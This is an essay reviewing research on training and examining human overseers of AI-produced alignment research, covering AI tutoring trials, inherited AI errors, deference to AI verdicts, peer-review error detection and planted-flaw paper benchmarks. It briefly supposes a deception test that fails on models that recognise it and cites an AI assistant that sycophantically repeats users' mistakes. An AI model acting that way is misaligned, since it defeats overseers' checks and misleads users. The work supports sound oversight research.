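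In September, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, reported a similar problem with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the right position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, with a smaller deduction for some people than for others. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been given the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI help. An exam that recorded only whether verdicts were right or wrong would miss this difference, which could matter for an overseer with more papers to review than anyone has time to read.

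Wu and colleagues also predicted people's final performance from their performance in the middle phase. For those who had used AI, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correct placements a minute, or about 6% of the actual average of 3.42. This error is much milder than the reversal in Othello. How long people worked alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not.

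### Trials in which AI teaching helped

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, found a clear benefit. It tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test with new questions and no help. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or about two extra correct answers out of 27. AI and human tutors differed by only 0.58 points, small enough for the researchers to call them equivalent. However, the second test followed in the same session. The video group also got no practice, which makes it a less demanding comparison than human tutoring.

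Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a tougher comparison and added a delayed test. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the control group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 points higher. A week later the control group averaged 50.0% and the AI group's advantage was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Since both groups studied for the same length of time, the advantage is a transfer effect relative to ordinary study, and it is probably positive.

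Students who had the AI write for them benefited much less. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were slightly worse. Only 9% of the AI users worked this way, and they chose to do so, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, people whom researchers steered away from asking for answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference.

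Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 58th percentile. That average combines chatbots that solve problems on request with tutors that refuse to, and comparisons with idle control groups with comparisons with hard-working ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), for example, describes a trial in which 165 British pupils learned at least as much from an AI tutor as from human tutors, but human experts checked every message and rewrote those they disliked. They sent 76.4% of the messages with at most two characters changed. A company short of experts couldn't supervise its AI teacher that closely.

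Students in these trials mostly learned facts or methods with settled answers. Judging research also requires not raising false alarms about sound work, which a fraction problem doesn't test. The nearest test of judgment that Trattner cites is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people discussed possible misinformation with an AI. Their judgments improved while they had the AI, but the judgments they made before getting help in each session did not become detectably more accurate. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether practice alone would have done better.

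### Trainee lawyers and doctors

Trials with professionals are fewer, and the most encouraging is in law. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial that four University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 upper-level law students. One task was to write a memo drawing together the law from a package of materials, which resembles the part of an overseer's job that involves combining evidence from many papers. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early on did better later, even after the researchers took it away. One of the professors told Law360, for *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. TaxProf Blog says more cautiously that AI did not harm later comprehension, and adds that it tended to improve weak drafts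 and make strong ones worse.

Experience may affect who benefits. In a trial with patent lawyers that Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. According to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the tool also critiques patent claims, and lawyers are trained to use it. Rapidly trained overseers would be more like the junior lawyers. They might also resemble the non-technical consultants in a study that Shen and Tamkin cite, who could do data science with AI but could no longer do it once the AI was taken away.

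In medicine, the results depend on the skill being taught. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combines 12 randomised trials of clinical simulation. AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgery and other invasive procedures, but not significantly better or worse for assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to what an overseer does. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a more positive trial of ultrasound diagnosis, with only 12 trainee radiologists, who scored 52 after learning with diagnostic software, 54 after lessons from an expert and 38 after studying alone.

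*ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* describes a trial with 45 first-year residents who studied for an hour a day. Some used textbooks and medical websites, some used only ChatGPT, and some used ChatGPT but spent one hour a week with a senior doctor who corrected its answers. The last group did best. An hour a week is feasible even when experts are scarce. It takes less of their time than checking every message, and it might also catch some of the AI's errors before trainees learn them.

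### Rules for the exam

The papers used in the exam should be new to the candidate, and preferably to the AI teacher too. Northcutt and colleagues commissioned new questions because AI models may have trained on old ones. Trattner also recommends varying how much the test differs from the practice material. Suppose a candidate practised on sycophancy papers in which test data had leaked into the training data. Another sycophancy paper with a leak would be an easy test. It would be harder to find a different kind of flaw in a sycophancy paper, or a leak in a paper on deception. A candidate who passed only the easy test might have learned little more than how to recognise a pattern.

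The exam should come some time after training. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, with later tests for professional use, because a one-week test can't show what people will remember after several months. Waiting could change the result in either direction. The benefit that Contractor and Reyes measured may have halved in a week, while the losses that Liu and colleagues measured within minutes may have been a temporary drop in effort. Contractor and Reyes didn't warn students about the second test, and only 5% had looked up anything more about the subject. Candidates for a certificate would know the date and could cram, so a certifying body would need some unannounced tests to find out what they retain.

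Examiners also have to say which resources are allowed. Trattner counts both a closed-book test and a test with sources as unaided, but they measure different abilities. Overseers would need the paper, its code and data, and statistical software. They could also have a search engine if it didn't return AI-written answers. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily look up syntax. An overseer's exam could also leave out anything the permitted tools supply.

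To judge the course, the certifying body needs a comparison group who train for the same number of hours without AI and sit the same exam. If both groups do badly, the AI may not be the problem. Finding enough people is difficult, because a trial would need roughly 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the average benefit above. About 30 in each group would be enough for an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's. With only a few dozen trainees, the certifying body could therefore detect serious harm from the AI teacher but not slight harm.

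Candidates need to be watched during the test. Two supervisors observed each room in Contractor and Reyes's first session, yet students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to break the rules on the test, by 5.6 percentage points by the supervisors' count and 9.6 by the students' own reports. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the immediate gain. They found no rule-breaking in the second session.

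Unsupervised tests can be misleading. Rismanchian and colleagues studied ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on a graph. On supervised placement tests, the odds of students answering word problems correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. On unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%. A college that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought its students were improving. The study is observational, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from 2% to 44%, but it is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would move the two results in opposite directions.

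### The objection that overseers will always have AI

Overseers will have AI tools at work, so an unaided exam tests them under conditions they won't face on the job. Trattner points out that a calculator is useful even if it doesn't teach arithmetic, and that a specialised tool can be worth having even if its users could never match it. The Othello results strengthen this objection, because if people who do well alone often do badly with AI, an unaided exam could reject those who would work best with it.

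The comparison with a calculator fails because an overseer's job is to catch mistakes in work that AI produced, while an accountant isn't employed to check the calculator. An AI assistant may well make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the paper, particularly if the two share training data. An overseer who can't judge a paper without the assistant can't notice when this happens. Shen and Tamkin argue similarly that people need to read and debug code themselves if they are to supervise an AI that writes it.

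The trials don't show that people with better unaided skills are better at overruling a mistaken AI. Several couldn't have shown this, because their AI was meant to be right every time. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solutions, Li and colleagues gave theirs the best move, and Wu and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right. The assistant in Trattner's fact-checking study also gave only correct verdicts. An overseer who always defers to the AI is useless, but people in these trials lost nothing by deferring.

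The objection would be more persuasive if a company had an AI checker that was always available and known to make different mistakes from the AI doing the research. Overseers could then safely rely on it, and their unaided ability would matter less. But someone would first have to establish, without relying on the checker, that its mistakes were different.

The objection does show that an unaided exam is not enough, because such an exam can't reveal whether a candidate who finds flaws alone would still report them when an AI reviewer says the paper is fine.

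### Testing with and without AI

A certifying body could therefore give each candidate two exams with different questions, one with the AI and one without. The exams should otherwise be alike. If ordinary coursework were compared with a supervised exam, a gap between the scores couldn't be attributed to AI because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes, the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. It would be sensible to hold the unaided exam first or on another day, in case people who have just lost the AI give up more easily.

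In the exam with AI, the assistant has to be wrong some of the time. Trattner recommends deciding when it will be wrong independently of how hard the question is, and reporting separately how people respond to good and bad advice. Suppose the exam includes 40 flawed papers, and the AI flags 30 of them and approves the other 10. Two candidates could get the same overall result in very different ways:

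| | Flags among the 30 flawed papers that the AI caught | Flags among the 10 flawed papers that the AI missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 30 | 0 | 75% |
| Candidate B | 25 | 5 | 75% |

Candidate A may be copying the AI. If the company holds back every paper that either the AI or the overseer flags, it stops 30 flawed papers with A and 35 with B. B is the better overseer, even though it wrongly cleared five papers that the AI had caught. The examiner would also need sound papers that the AI wrongly flags, to make sure that B isn't disagreeing at random.

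Ten papers are too few to measure this well. A candidate who flags 5 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. More papers would be hard to find, because each must contain a flaw that the examiner is sure of and the AI misses. Two exams of 80 papers each would also take four working weeks at an hour per paper, compared with two weeks for one exam. Splitting 80 papers between the two exams would take two weeks in total, but a typical candidate's d′ on each exam would be uncertain by about ±0.86.

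If there isn't time for two full exams, the certifying body could spend most of the available time on the unaided exam and give a shorter one with AI help, using mostly papers the AI gets wrong. A candidate who passed only the unaided exam could review papers before seeing the AI's opinion. One who passed only the exam with AI help might still be useful as an assistant, but the company shouldn't count that person's approval as an independent check.

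## Experiments on errors people keep after learning from an AI

A candidate can do well in an unaided exam and still repeat mistakes learned from an AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had 199 people sort images of fictitious tissue samples into healthy and diseased. Half had advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Everyone then sorted samples without advice. Averaged over the samples that had a right answer, people who had used the AI scored about 94% and the others about 98%, so both groups would meet most pass marks. But more than three-quarters of the first group's mistakes were on the kind of sample the AI had got wrong.

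Most of the training trials compared total scores, which would hide errors like these. It also matters when researchers measured the errors, because someone who goes along with a wrong verdict while it is on the screen may only be deferring to it and might judge the same case correctly alone.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Each sample in Vicente and Matute's task was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Participants judged whether it showed disease, which a dark majority indicated for half of them and a light majority for the rest. The AI gave the right advice on 50 of the first 60 samples, but it was wrong about all ten that were 40% dark. People without AI misjudged those ten 6% of the time, and people with AI 35% of the time. When the AI was switched off for another 25 samples, the rates were 5% for people who had never had it and 18% for people who had.

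The AI's error spread to a kind of sample it had never given advice on. Five of the later samples were exactly half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its error, while people who had not used it did so for 43%.

In a further experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without AI. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples while they had it and 33% afterwards, a drop that was not statistically significant. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% once they had the AI, so doing the task well beforehand didn't protect them. About 81% said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. So if a trainee says she knows her AI tutor is fallible, that is weak evidence that she hasn't picked up its errors.

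The same researchers replicated the result with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). After the AI was switched off, people who had used it misjudged 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for people who had never had it. A third group, who had read a short warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, misjudged 15%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. A warning is easy to give, so a training course should include one, but it can't replace a test.

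Neither paper shows that the errors last. The 2026 session took about 13 minutes, and the 2023 paper tested people in a single sitting, although it describes an influence "in the long term". Vicente and Matute acknowledge that some participants may have been slow to start looking carefully again, in which case the errors might be gone by the next day. The participants were students and members of the public who had no stake in the work. Evidence from real practice is limited, but Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

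### Learning an error without copying it

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people can pick up an AI's bias even when they always answer before seeing the AI's answer. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but the AI answered "sad" about 65% of the time. On each trial, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. Before seeing any of the AI's answers, 50 participants answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing the AI's answers, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time overall, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no significant change.

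In another task, people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. An AI that overstated the share by 25 points shifted their own estimates by only about 2 points, and an accurate AI made their estimates more accurate. Participants believed the accurate AI had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. An examiner therefore can't find inherited errors by asking candidates what they picked up from the AI. A course also can't prevent these errors by stopping people from learning from the AI, since that would remove the benefit of a good tutor.

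In both tasks, people saw the AI's answers throughout, so the results show that their own judgment changed, but not that the change lasts without the AI. Glickman and Sharot came closer to testing that with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of line-ups, up from 32%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. People did both rounds of line-ups in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed on how long such effects last.

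Experts can form false beliefs from an AI's labels too. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients and a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless and the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100 for each group. The physicians saw the outcome for every patient, yet at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

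The physicians had treated 89% of the first group and only 56% of the second, so they saw fewer recoveries in the second. Something similar could happen to an overseer whose AI tutor said that papers using one research method were usually reliable. She would check those papers less, find fewer flaws in them, and take that as confirmation. The physicians gave their ratings right after the task, so this experiment doesn't show that the belief lasted either.

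### Deference while the AI's verdict is in view

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied only deference. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark, 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, was easy to work out from notes showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

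When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger distance from the fair mark with the AI label, comes from a regression that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

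For an overseer, a harsh mark corresponds to an AI flagging a sound paper, and a generous mark to an AI approving a flawed one. Approving a flawed paper is usually more dangerous, so the result is mildly reassuring. But grading a short exercise from an annotated list is very different from reviewing research, where the reviewer has to find the faults. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that the teachers most likely to leave a harsh AI mark uncorrected were younger, had postgraduate degrees and were confident with technology. Many applicants for a fast course in AI oversight would fit that description.

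*Bias in the Loop* also found that attitudes mattered, in an experiment where 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had taken from company emissions reports. People sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People flagged fewer figures when they had to type in a correction for each one. An exam that required a long justification for each rejection, but not for each approval, could therefore make candidates look more deferential than they are.

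People may also defer to an AI after checking its answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and stated their confidence again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. After the research they were more confident in the AI's answer than they had been at the start, even when it was wrong, and some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but they finished with 73% to 74% correct, while GPT-4 alone got 75%.

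This goes further than the teachers' deference because the participants had come to believe the answers more strongly. Nobody retested them later, so it is unknown whether they kept those beliefs. They also knew little about the topics, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might do better.

The paper also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. On one of its two tasks, people may have done this by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the AI's answer when they didn't. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers to a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. An AI scores 75%, on the questions the person knows and on the others alike. Together they score

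40% + (60% × 0.75) = 85%

A person and an AI together can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never judges whether an unfamiliar answer is right. A good exam result with AI help is therefore not enough to show that a candidate can evaluate the AI's work.

### What shared misses cost

Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of 1,000 flawed papers, and two people each miss 30%. The first person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, so that person catches 70 of the 100 papers the AI missed, and 3% of all the flawed papers get past both the AI and the person. The second person misses 80 of those 100 papers and 220 of the other 900. That person has the same 70% detection rate but catches only 20 of the papers the AI missed, so 8% get past both.

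An ordinary exam would barely distinguish the two people. Out of 40 flawed papers, the AI would miss about four, and of those four the first person would miss about one and the second about three. To tell the two people apart, the examiner has to choose papers that the AI gets wrong. Ten such papers are too few to measure a candidate's detection rate precisely, but enough to separate people who differ this much. If the examiner fails anyone who misses six or more of the ten, about 5% of people like the first and 97% of people like the second will fail. Someone who misses half of what the AI misses would fail only 38% of the time, so the examiner needs more papers to detect smaller overlaps.

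Shared errors don't prove that people learned them from an AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that even before ChatGPT came out, the pattern of errors among people on the forecasting site Metaculus had a correlation of 0.87 with that of language models. The paper's explanation is that the models had learned from the same media and public debate as the forecasters. After ChatGPT's release the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas one would expect it to rise if forecasters were picking up the models' errors. One possible explanation the paper offers is that forecasters noticed the errors and corrected for them.

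### Exam papers that the teaching AI gets wrong

A company deciding whether to rely on an overseer needs to know how large the overlap is, whatever its cause. A certifying body that wants to improve its course also needs to know how much of the overlap comes from the AI teacher.

Examiners could start by giving the AI tutor a large set of papers with settled answers, several times each, and keeping those it gets wrong every time, since its students are less likely to have picked up a mistake it makes only occasionally. As in the exam with AI help, the set should include sound papers that the AI wrongly flags. The exam should also include similar papers that the AI judges correctly, or candidates could pass by always contradicting what their tutor would have said. Some papers should differ from anything the tutor discussed, because the tissue experiments suggest that an inherited error can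 spread to new cases.

This procedure would miss errors that start with the trainee. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by usefulness for survival and then got advice from an AI assistant. The assistant repeated some of their mistakes, and the more it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. An AI tutor could similarly reinforce a trainee's misconception, even if it would answer an examiner's question on the same point correctly. To find such errors, the certifying body would have to read the tutoring conversations and write exam questions about the mistakes in them.

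The papers that an AI gets wrong may be hard for everybody, so a trainee who gets them wrong too may not have learned the errors from the AI. To find out, the certifying body could randomly assign each trainee to one of two AI teachers that make different mistakes, then test everyone on the papers that either teacher gets wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Share missed of flawed papers that only model A misses | Share missed of flawed papers that only model B misses |
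|---|---|---|
| People taught by model A | 60% | 40% |
| People taught by model B | 45% | 55% |

Each group does 15 points worse than the other on its own teacher's blind spots, as we would expect if students inherit their teacher's errors. A difference in difficulty alone would make both groups do worse on the harder set, and a difference in ability alone would make the weaker group do worse on both sets. A third group taught by humans could reveal errors that both models pass on.

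If the effect were as large as in Vicente and Matute's 2023 study (18% against 5%), and people varied as much, such a comparison would need about 55 trainees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A certifying body with only a few dozen trainees a year would have to combine several years' results. The delay of a week or more before the exam also matters, because none of these experiments followed anyone that long.

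### Errors that everyone shares

None of these methods can detect an error that the AI, the examiners and the answer key share. Suppose alignment researchers generally trust a certain test for deception, but the test fails on models that recognise it. The AI teachers, the human teachers and the people who wrote the answer key all learned about the test from the researchers' papers. The exam includes a paper that relies on the test, and the answer key lists the paper as sound. A candidate who approves the paper is marked correct, while one who sees the problem and flags it is given a false alarm, which lowers her d′.

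Comparing groups wouldn't help, because people taught by either model or by humans would all approve the paper. Keys built from expert opinion are especially prone to this problem. A key based on later experimental results would be safer, where such results exist. Until an experiment exposes the fault in the deception test, the examiner can't know that the candidate who lost the mark was right.

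## Experiments with planted errors in papers and models

An examiner who plants an error in a paper knows the paper is flawed without asking experts. Medical journals were testing their reviewers this way in the 1990s, and AI researchers now produce hundreds of flawed papers to test language models. Both kinds of work offer methods for examining alignment overseers. One of the journal experiments was a randomised trial of whether a short course makes people better at finding errors, which an exam for rapidly trained overseers would also have to measure.

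### What journal reviewers missed

In an experiment from 1998, the BMJ, a general medical journal, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports changed the number of errors they found. The same year, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for another journal an invented report of a migraine trial with ten major errors. About two-thirds of those who replied did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

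A larger experiment at the BMJ gave 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

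These counts understate how well the reviewers did, because a reviewer who has found enough errors to condemn a paper has little reason to look for more. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer in the eight-error experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them. In the larger experiment, reviewers without special training found on average only 2.13 of the nine major errors (24%) in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. An overseer's main job is to decide whether a paper is fit to act on, and by that standard the detection rate was 76%.

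But a paper with nine major errors is unusually easy to reject. In the first paper, reviewers found 29% of the major errors. If every error were equally hard to find and each find were independent, the chance of finding at least one of nine would be

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁹ = 95%

With a single error, it would be 29%. Real errors differ in difficulty, and some reviewers look harder than others, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, a candidate could do well on papers with nine flaws and miss the flaw in most papers that have only one. If overseers will mostly see papers with one serious flaw, the exam papers should have one each.

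The results also suggest that reviewers differ by more than luck. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find each error, and only chance had separated them, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Roughly half of the variance must therefore have another source. Skill and effort are both possible sources, but results from a single paper can't separate them. An exam that candidates have strong reasons to take seriously would reduce the differences in effort.

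### A day of training

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned the 607 reviewers to a full-day workshop, a package of the same material to study at home, or no training. The course covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, with practical exercises. Everyone reviewed one paper beforehand, a second two to three months after the training, and a third about six months later.

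| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine. On the third and last paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and the number of comparisons. They conclude that short training has only a slight effect.

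That is discouraging for rapid training, but it doesn't show that people forgot what they had learned. The trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. Perhaps the untrained reviewers learned from practice, or the third paper was easier for people who hadn't taken the course. Testing everyone on the same mixture of papers at each stage, in a different order for each person, would have made these explanations easier to tell apart.

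The rise in rejections is also hard to interpret. All three papers deserved rejection, so the false-alarm rate could not be measured, and any reviewer who became harsher scored better. The trained reviewers named more of the planted errors, so they probably learned something, but someone who writes more criticisms will also find more errors by luck. A trial of a course for overseers would need to include sound papers to test whether the course improves judgment or only makes overseers harsher.

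Reviewers' opinions of the training did not show how well it worked. Of those who answered a question about it, more than 80% in each trained group expected to write better reviews. The reviewers who stayed in the trial were also better to begin with. They had found an average of 2.67 errors in the first paper, compared with 2.11 for those who dropped out after it. A certifying body that reported results only for people who finished its course could therefore make the course look better than it was.

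Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials.

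A course for alignment overseers would probably last longer than a day. There is little evidence about courses of several weeks, and Schroter and colleagues suggest trying something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. They point to earlier research in which longer training was associated with better reviews. One analysis, in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), compared 286 pairs of reviews. Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored 0.25 standard deviations higher. Having a doctorate, holding a senior post and reviewing many papers a year made no detectable difference. The analysis measured the general quality of reviews, not the detection of planted errors, and better reviewers may have been more likely to study statistics in the first place. Still, it suggests that a certifying body shouldn't accept seniority or a long record of reviewing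 instead of a test.

Beginners can do well when the task is narrow. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that early-career researchers who learned to use an online checklist were more accurate than journals' usual review process at spotting inadequate reporting of clinical trials. They had the checklist in front of them, and noticing that a report leaves out how patients were assigned is much easier than judging whether the assignment was fair. But an examiner could allow a checklist in an unaided exam, since it isn't an AI tool. Missing information may also be something that AI reviewers overlook. When Litvak pooled every AI system's comments on 100 planted errors, the seven errors that none had found were all made by deleting information from a paper instead of changing it.

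### How researchers make flawed papers now

Writing convincing errors by hand is slow, which is one reason the journal experiments used so few papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models do most of this work. They started with 623 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025. A model listed the main claims in each paper, then rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported one of those claims. The rewritten text had to be coherent, and the error had to be a serious conceptual one that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

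GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together produced 13,179 errors. A fresh copy of the model that had written each error then judged whether it was too easy and, if not, tried to find it in the altered paper. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the copy found, leaving 2,192 (17%). They then removed papers that would not convert into a readable document and kept at most one error per paper from each model, which gave them 713 flawed papers. Human researchers checked 58 of the errors and judged 57 to be genuine. The other could not be detected without outside information.

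The filter is the most useful part for an examiner. Running it with the AI that taught the candidates, or with the checker they will use at work, would produce many more flawed papers that the AI approves than searching for naturally occurring ones would.

A single failed attempt does not show that a model can't find an error. GPT-5 later reviewed papers containing its own errors, all of which a copy of it had already missed once, and found 31% of the errors. A more lenient marking rule and a change in the papers' format explain some of this result, but chance probably contributed too.

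Xi and colleagues tested five models on the finished set and let each suggest up to ten passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, with at least one correct passage in 39.1% of papers, but its first choice was correct in only 9.0%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2%, and the other three scored between 19.8% and 23.4%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically suggested nine passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested four, so part of their lead came from guessing more. Every paper contained a planted error, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

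Those models are now more than a year old. The best system in Litvak's tests, from November 2026, found 71% of the planted errors, but the papers and errors were different, so the rise from 39% doesn't measure progress. Results also depend on the kind of error and the tools available. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also from November, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and divided them into general, mathematical, numerical and citation errors at three levels of severity. In astrophysics, Claude was better at finding mathematical and numerical errors when it worked as a coding agent than when it answered in a single call. A system that looked up the cited papers was by far the best at finding citation errors, but in machine learning it had no clear advantage over the best single model. An overseer's exam should also report results by kind of error, because an overseer who finds every sign error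 but no faulty inferences could still have a respectable average score.

### Knowing that a paper is wrong and knowing why

A candidate can reject a flawed paper for the wrong reason. Suppose test data has leaked into a paper's training data, and she rejects the paper because she thinks its sample is too small. Her verdict is right, but she has missed the flaw and would approve a paper with the same leak and a larger sample.

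*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of test material that separates the two abilities. (Recchia and Mangat also led the experiment in which freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.) The collection contains worked answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. Experts have checked each answer and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded what is wrong. In one medical set, the flaws are AI models' own mistakes on questions chosen because models got them wrong. Experts wrote the flawed answers to the science questions, and a model wrote those in mathematics.

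Recchia and colleagues asked AI models whether each answer was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed answers from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. On the medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed answers, while a single clinician did so in 34%. A panel of clinicians, like the one that supplied the answer key, might have done better. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

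The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the fault in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of these items may be ambiguous, because the experts often disagreed. Similarly, a safety assessment may correctly conclude that a model is safe while relying on an argument that would also have cleared a dangerous one. An overseer ought to catch such flawed reasoning, but an examiner can't fairly mark candidates on it unless specialists agree what the fault is.

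An overseer's exam should therefore ask for reasons for approvals as well as rejections. If only rejections needed reasons, candidates could save effort by approving more papers. Marking need not take much expert time. In *FLAWS*, an automatic marker agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases about whether a model had located the error. But the marker checked only whether the model had pointed to the right passage, so a person would still have to read the explanations.

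### Matched pairs

Most of these collections could also supply sound papers, since the examiner has the original of each altered one. *Tampered ML (2026)* pairs original proposals for machine-learning experiments with tampered versions and describes each flaw. An examiner could give half the candidates the original and the other half the tampered version, then swap the halves for the next pair. No candidate would see both versions of the same item, and the flawed and sound items would be equally well written on average.

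The two versions must differ only in the flaw. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a small chemistry pilot in which an AI model reviewed a verified laboratory result and five altered versions. Each altered version was supposed to change exactly one fact, but Lavinda acknowledges that several changed more. One also made a claim about purity, so if a reviewer objected to it, the examiner couldn't be sure which change had caused the objection. The model detected three of the five intended flaws when first asked for a routine evaluation. It also raised speculative concerns about the verified result, and testing it only on flawed versions would not have revealed this.

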